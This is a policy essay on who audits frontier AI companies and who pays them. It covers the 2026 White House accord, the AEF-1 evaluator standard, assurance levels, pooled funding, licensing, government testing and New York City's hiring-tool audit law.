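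An overall grade can also hide the weakness that matters most. If the six areas count equally, a company with a B in five of them and a D for existential safety averages 2.67 on the usual four-point scale, which is above a C+. Counts of violations in clothing factory audits had the same problem.

Grades based on public documents largely reward what companies publish. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported the finding in the public August risk report that AI had not yet doubled the speed of research at Anthropic. An outside grader could not have known that the claim was less certain in the private version. A company can also do good work that it doesn't publish, and Google DeepMind told the *Guardian* in July 2025 that the index hadn't captured all of its safety efforts. xAI responded to Reuters about the December edition with "Legacy media lies", apparently an automated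 reply.

Grades have risen since the first edition in December 2024, when OpenAI received a D+ and Meta an F, but this is weak evidence that the index changed anyone's conduct. FLI changed its indicators and some of its graders between editions, much as ESG raters revise their methods, and companies faced new laws and public pressure to publish safety policies over the same period. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) went from a D to an F in July 2025 and back to a D five months later, which suggests that a one-grade change can result as much from the grading as from changes at the company.

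## Proposed rules for who may audit AI companies and who pays them

An outside grader can judge an AI company without its permission, but an auditor needs permission to see inside. On 29 September 2026, six companies promised to give an auditor that access when their leaders and President Trump signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed, along with OpenAI's president and Elon Musk for xAI (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

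The accord calls for four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use for things like dangerous skills in hacking or biology. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent outside "auditor or evaluator" checks it again. An independent committee of the company's board receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

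Nobody can enforce the commitments in the accord. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, although the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the commitments into law.

The first deadlines came out of a meeting between officials and the companies on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have the board committee meet, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies are therefore due to hire auditors a month before they have to finish the standards the auditors will presumably check.

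The auditors themselves have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The White House statement, as reported, also named no auditors. It isn't clear whether existing arrangements would count. METR is an "evaluator", which the accord accepts, but the December statement refers to hiring an auditor, and METR took no payment from Anthropic.

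### What the accord leaves open

The accord doesn't specify who is qualified to audit an AI company, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Avani Desai, who runs the cybersecurity assessment firm Schellman, makes this complaint in *Schellman CEO* (2026). A firm could help design a company's controls and then audit them without breaking the accord. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would benefit from rules that favour established firms, but she is right about the gap.

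Without such rules, careful auditors may also lose business to careless ones. *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor's commentary in Federal News Network, argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut. New York's garages faced the same problem even though they had to use the state's test.

The accord also doesn't require anyone to show the auditors' findings to the public. The auditors report to the board committee. Yet Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that the signatories expect the accord's four layers to give the public confidence in the technology.

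The audit's narrow scope may matter more than any of these gaps. The auditor has to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", in the wording quoted by Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). An honest auditor could therefore give a clean report to a company whose controls work as designed but are too weak.

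Some of these gaps already existed in 2023, when the White House announced voluntary safety commitments from AI companies. O'Brien and Miller noted then that the commitments called for outside oversight of AI systems without saying who would audit them.

Several proposals would fill the gaps in different ways:

| Design | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Who supervises the auditor | Who sees the findings |
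|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company | The company, apparently | Nobody named | The board committee |
| Evaluators' own standard | The company | Anyone, if pay doesn't depend on the findings | Nobody with the power to punish | The board and, with redactions, the public |
| Auditor of auditors | The company, at least at first | The company, at least at first | A non-profit whose standards the government approves | The board in full, the public in summary |
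| Pooled fund | Whoever runs the fund | All the companies, through a levy | Whoever runs the fund | Depends on the fund's rules |
| Licensed verifiers | Usually the company, from a licensed list | Usually the company | A licensing authority | Depends on the law |
| Industry body | The body, using its own examiners | Member companies | A government agency | The body, which can publish penalties |
| Government testing | The government | Taxpayers | The government | The government and the company |
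| Certification tied to insurance | The company, from approved firms | The company | The owner of the standard | Customers and insurers |

### The evaluators' own standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, the association whose members Bak-Coleman criticised for their ties to one another, wrote the AEF-1 standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first set of standards for evaluating frontier AI. Under AEF-1, evaluators' pay should not depend on their results, and they should disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. They should also choose their own methods instead of just confirming the company's.

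METR, Transluce and the biosecurity group SecureBio were early adopters of AEF-1, according to AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter's proposals go considerably beyond AEF-1's rules on pay and disclosure. More than 100 people signed it in September 2026, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan.

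The letter asks every frontier company to admit several evaluators with different expertise and to let them publish their disagreements. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff, and should be able to go straight to the board. The letter also asks for protection from retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unflattering report.

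Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI does not meet these conditions because it limits which employees Apollo may speak to freely. Anthropic's redactions of METR's report are harder to judge. The letter would let a company remove information only within a limited period and only to protect a few critical interests, but one of these is intellectual property. Anthropic could probably have cited that exception to remove much of the same evidence about how it speeds up its research.

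The letter only partly answers Bak-Coleman's objections. It says AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it. It doesn't rule out donors who have invested in the companies, which is the connection that worried Bak-Coleman. Evaluators would, however, have to disclose and mitigate any potential conflicts. Having several evaluators should help because they can expose each other's mistakes, but it would help less if they all relied on the same few donors.

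Several signatories lead or work for evaluation groups, including Transluce, METR and SecureBio, so they were proposing terms for their own profession, although everyone signed in a personal capacity. Most of the terms would make evaluators' reports more credible, but they would also give evaluators more access and steadier funding. A company that ignores the terms faces no penalty beyond bad publicity. The letter says that such conditions should increasingly be codified and enforced.

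### How much an audit can rule out

Two audits can both end in a clean report even if one took three weeks and the other three years. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that a reader can tell how much the auditor was in a position to notice:

| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model from the outside, plus limited internal information about it | Yes |
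| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals, safety documents, records of computing power, staff in several departments | Expected by mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The full internals of every model, with authority to examine any concern | Not yet |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Enough of the company's systems, hardware and governance to detect active deception | Not yet |

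Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Audits at these levels can find mistakes but will probably miss deliberate fraud, so no audit can currently assure the public that a determined company hasn't deceived its auditor.

METR's work at Anthropic was close to AAL-2 in length and use of internal data, but it concentrated on one question, while AAL-2 also covers the company's practices more broadly. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge whole companies because a correct finding about one part can mislead readers about the rest. A company may have its best-behaved model tested while using a riskier one internally. It may protect its public service well but store the model itself on poorly secured machines, where a thief could copy it and run it without safeguards.

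Audits also go out of date quickly. If a company gives a model a new tool or loosens a filter, last month's report may no longer be accurate. Under the proposal, each certificate would list the conditions it depends on and would lapse or lose its grade when they changed. Such a certificate for the Karachi factory that RINA audited would at least have shown readers what had to stay the same after the audit.

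Brundage and colleagues also say that, like financial auditors, an AI auditor should infer that withheld information is unfavorable if a company refuses access without a good reason. This would reduce the benefit of hiding information, but it wouldn't settle the most common disputes, in which the company has a plausible reason for refusing.

### Limits on one client's share of revenue

In other industries, an auditor's independence comes into question if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its annual fees. The honesty condition shows why such limits matter. If exposure of a false pass would cost an auditor all its business, it does better to be honest when

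chance of detection > chance of losing the client × client's share of the auditor's business

Suppose a strict report has a 40% chance of driving the client away. An auditor that gets half its income from that client gains from a false pass unless the chance of detection exceeds 20%. If the client provides only 10%, the threshold falls to 4%.

However, there are very few frontier AI companies. An auditor that charged all six signatories of the accord equal fees and had no other clients would get 16.7% of its revenue from each. It would need seven clients paying equal fees to bring each one's share below 15%, and ten to bring it down to 10%. Brundage and colleagues recognise this problem and don't set a limit. They suggest that frontier AI might need a higher limit, or that auditors could also work for other kinds of clients.

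That second solution favours large accounting and cybersecurity firms, whose AI clients would be a small part of their business. But these firms may also want to sell consulting to the companies they audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore call for strictly separating audits from other services. They also say that lead auditors should hold no shares in the company they audit, and that people should have to observe a waiting period when they move between auditors and AI companies.

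So many experts have worked at AI companies that a long waiting period could leave too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues would make an exception for recent employees who handle a narrow technical question for a lead auditor with no such ties. They admit that the lead auditor could then be a front for the person doing the real work. Making lead auditors sign their findings might help, as it has improved results in financial auditing.

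### An auditor of auditors

After the accounting scandal at Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to supervise the firms that audit listed companies. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar non-profit for AI that would set standards, certify auditors, review the quality of their work and revoke the credentials of those whose work was poor. The government would have final approval of its standards.

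Such a body would make a careless audit riskier for the auditor by raising the chance of detection in the formula above. The size of the increase depends on what the body examines. If it only reads an auditor's files, it can tell whether the auditor skipped a step, but it may not be able to tell a false measurement from a true one. Gujarat's back-checkers repeated the measurements. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to document their methods well enough for somebody else to repeat them, which would make back-checks possible if companies gave a second team access.

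Supervising auditors doesn't stop a company from choosing the most lenient licensed one. Brundage and colleagues say that banning payment for particular results isn't enough either, because an auditor may still worry about losing future work or access. They would prefer auditors to be financially independent of the companies they audit, and they call for progress towards this by the end of 2026, which is also the deadline for the accord's signatories to hire their auditors.

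Many of the paper's authors, including staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and UL Solutions, would gain from a larger audit market, though the paper says that being listed as an author doesn't imply agreement with every claim. The accord does not create a supervisory body of this kind.

### A pooled fund

The most direct way to break the financial link between auditors and the companies they audit is a common fund. AI companies would pay a levy into it, perhaps based on revenue or computing power, and a separate body would choose the auditors and pay them from the fund. Gujarat's experiment paid its auditors from a pool. A fee on listed companies already funds the American accounting board, although that fee pays for supervision, not the audits.

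Pooling audit fees could reduce how much an auditor loses by angering a client. In a hypothetical market, six companies each pay a different auditor $5 million a year. If one company drops its auditor after a harsh report, that auditor loses the whole $5 million. If the companies instead pay into a $30 million pool and one leaves, the pool can split the loss equally among all six auditors, so the strict auditor loses only about $830,000. With a compulsory levy, it would lose nothing, because the company couldn't leave.

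A pool doesn't give an auditor access, however. A company could admit an assigned auditor and then answer its questions slowly, or claim that most of the evidence is too sensitive to share. Companies would also have good reason to seek seats on the fund's board, as Bangladesh's factory owners did with the safety inspectorate, because control over the fund would be valuable. Random assignment may also be harder than it was in Gujarat, because few groups can do the work and some have ties to the companies they might be assigned to audit.

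The open letter's request for funding that continues after an unflattering report points toward a funding pool, but the letter doesn't specify one. The accord doesn't provide for one either, and a compulsory levy would need a law.

### Licensed verifiers and legal protection

*The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026), a June discussion draft of a federal law, would create a licence for AI auditors. Only a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) could carry out the audits it describes.

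These audits would go further than the accord's. The verifier would check whether a developer complied with the law and whether its safety framework, governance and handling of detected risks were adequate to reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. A company with weak controls couldn't pass just because they worked as designed. But the verifier would have to decide what level of risk is acceptable, and companies would have a strong incentive to find a lenient verifier.

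Licensing keeps out unqualified auditors, but it doesn't make the qualified ones strict. Competition made New York's garages more lenient even though they were all licensed. How strict licensed AI auditors were would depend on how closely the licensing authority compared them, and on whether a company could change auditors after a bad report.

Some proposals would also reward companies for passing audits. California's SB 813, as first proposed in 2025, would have given developers a legal defence against some injury and property claims if an approved private body had certified their models. Supporters argue that this would persuade companies to volunteer for audits and give them a clear standard to meet.

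The same reward can make the certificate less reliable. If a certificate saves a company $10 million in expected damages, the company will want it even if no customer believes it. Similarly, insurers that need a credit rating to satisfy their regulator have little reason to care whether it is accurate. Lawsuits also help to expose false passes, partly because courts can make a company hand over documents. A complete defence would discourage these lawsuits more than a weaker one that courts would ignore if the victim showed that the certifier had missed something obvious.

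### An industry body

American stockbrokers answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules, examines its members and can fine or expel them. The members pay for it, and the SEC must approve most of its rules. A similar body for AI companies could hire well-paid technical staff and change its rules faster than a government agency usually can.

Because one body would examine every company, none of them could look for an easier auditor. The Bangladesh Accord's shared inspectorate had the same advantage. But the companies might come to control the body through their fees, their expertise and their seats on its board. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can antagonize almost any one of them without endangering itself. An AI body with six members paying equal fees would get a sixth of its budget from each.

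The largest companies could also write rules that they can easily afford to follow and smaller rivals can't. They might all agree on a standard that is too low, which could be harder to notice than one lenient auditor because there would be no stricter auditor for comparison.

So far the industry has agreed to something much weaker. The accord's signatories promised to meet regularly and develop standards and best practices, but the accord provides no examiners and no power to punish anyone.

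### Government testing

Government testers don't need a company's fees, and some can use classified knowledge about weapons or cyberattacks that a private auditor would not have. In May 2026, the US government announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate new models before release. The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026) reports that officials had renegotiated earlier agreements from the Biden administration.

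An executive order of 2 June then led to a broader voluntary framework. Goryachev (2026) writes in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* that companies can submit advanced models for testing up to 30 days before public release. The White House reviewed the framework with several AI companies in early August.

The main weakness of the White House's framework for evaluating AI models is its secrecy. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the administration had no plans to publish it and that only a select group of companies would know the details. On 9 September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to release it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

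There are good reasons to hide the test questions, since a company could train its model on them and a test about biological weapons may contain dangerous information. It is harder to justify hiding who decides, what subjects the tests cover and what happens to a model that fails. Outsiders who don't know these things can't tell how much to conclude from a pass.

A voluntary system also lets companies refuse access to testers. Even when they agree, a test in the last 30 days before release comes too late for any risks from earlier internal use. Officials also have conflicts of interest. An administration that wants American companies to stay ahead may not welcome a finding that delays a release, and its testers could feel pressure even if companies pay them no fees.

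### Certification tied to insurance

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) takes a more commercial approach. Its standard, AIUC-1, covers AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user), and the company also arranges insurance for them. In principle, insurers that have to pay for an agent's mistakes will want accurate tests, as fire insurers did when they relied on UL.

Desai reports that AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, have announced a joint service. It combines AIUC-1 certification with a SOC 2 examination, in which an accountant reports on how well a company protects its customers' data. The AIUC-1 part includes technical tests of the company's AI agents, which auditors repeat every quarter. Repeating the tests partly addresses the problem of outdated certificates, though a company can change an agent many times in three months.

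Businesses that buy AI agents have good reason to care about the result, because a faulty agent could leak their data or make an expensive mistake. Such failures should also be common enough for insurers to learn from. The arrangement is less suited to the dangers that most concern frontier evaluators. A certificate for a customer service agent is little evidence of what the developer's unreleased models do inside its own systems, and rare catastrophes produce few claims for insurers to learn from.

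AIUC also has mixed incentives. If it bears part of the insured losses, a lenient standard costs it money, but a strict one could lead fewer companies to seek certification and buy insurance. Which incentive is stronger depends on how much of the risk it keeps.

Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks from ordinary policies, because companies might otherwise assume that an existing policy covers these risks and see no need for a separate one. They also suggest that governments require frontier companies to have insurance that explicitly covers AI risks before selling to public agencies.

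### The case for auditors paid by the company

It is fair for AI companies to pay for their audits because they create the risks, and they have money available now. Companies paying their own auditors has led to many conflicts of interest in other industries, but public funding has to compete with other spending, and donor funding has produced the ties that Bak-Coleman and Gyges criticise.

Payment would also allow the field to grow. METR is small, and an AAL-3 audit would need a lead auditor for several years along with many subcontractors. Law firms, accounting firms and cybersecurity testers could hire and train auditors if they expected a steady income from the work. If rules ban companies from paying auditors before another source of money exists, a few unpaid groups could be left to cover an industry that is growing much faster than they are.

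Access is probably the best argument for letting AI companies choose and pay their auditors. A company may share its most valuable secrets more readily with a firm that it has chosen and can sue for a leak. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors and product-testing laboratories under strict contracts. A contract can also protect the auditor by guaranteeing its fee and access whatever it finds. Unpaid evaluators usually depend on the company's goodwill for access.

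These are good reasons for companies to pay for audits, but weaker reasons for letting each company choose its auditor and dismiss it at will. A company could pay a fixed fee for a fixed term to an auditor selected by someone else, and could object if the auditor worked for a competitor. The company would trust the auditor less and might be less willing to share information, but a contract or a law could still require it to give access.

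Desai warns that if audits become too expensive for smaller developers, part of the market will go without them. The required level of audit could depend on the size of the risk, with AAL-1 for most developers and deeper audits for the few companies training the most capable models.

### New York City's hiring-tool audits

Most of these designs haven't yet produced results, but New York City's Local Law 144 has required audits since 2023 of AI systems that help employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The employer chooses and pays the auditor, who must not have helped develop the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or the tool's maker.

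The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and for racial and ethnic groups:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest selection rate of any group

If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The employer has to publish this number, but the law doesn't set a minimum, so no employer can fail. The audit also doesn't have to cover age or disability, or test whether the tool picks good employees.

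Employers also have a lot of freedom to decide that the law doesn't apply to them. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule human judgement. An employer whose managers make the final decision may conclude that it needs no audit.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18, or about 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. Outsiders can't tell whether an employer without a report is breaking the law, doesn't use such a tool or has decided that its tool is outside the rules. An employer whose audit turned out badly has a reason to decide that the rules don't cover its tool, since publishing the result could help rejected candidates sue.

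The penalties are small, up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones. The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations, but candidates seldom know that a tool rejected them, so few can complain. In December 2025, New York's state comptroller reported that the responsible city department had received only two complaints about such tools. Operators at the city's helpline misdirected three quarters of the test calls made by the comptroller's staff.

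The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one that wasn't complying. The comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.
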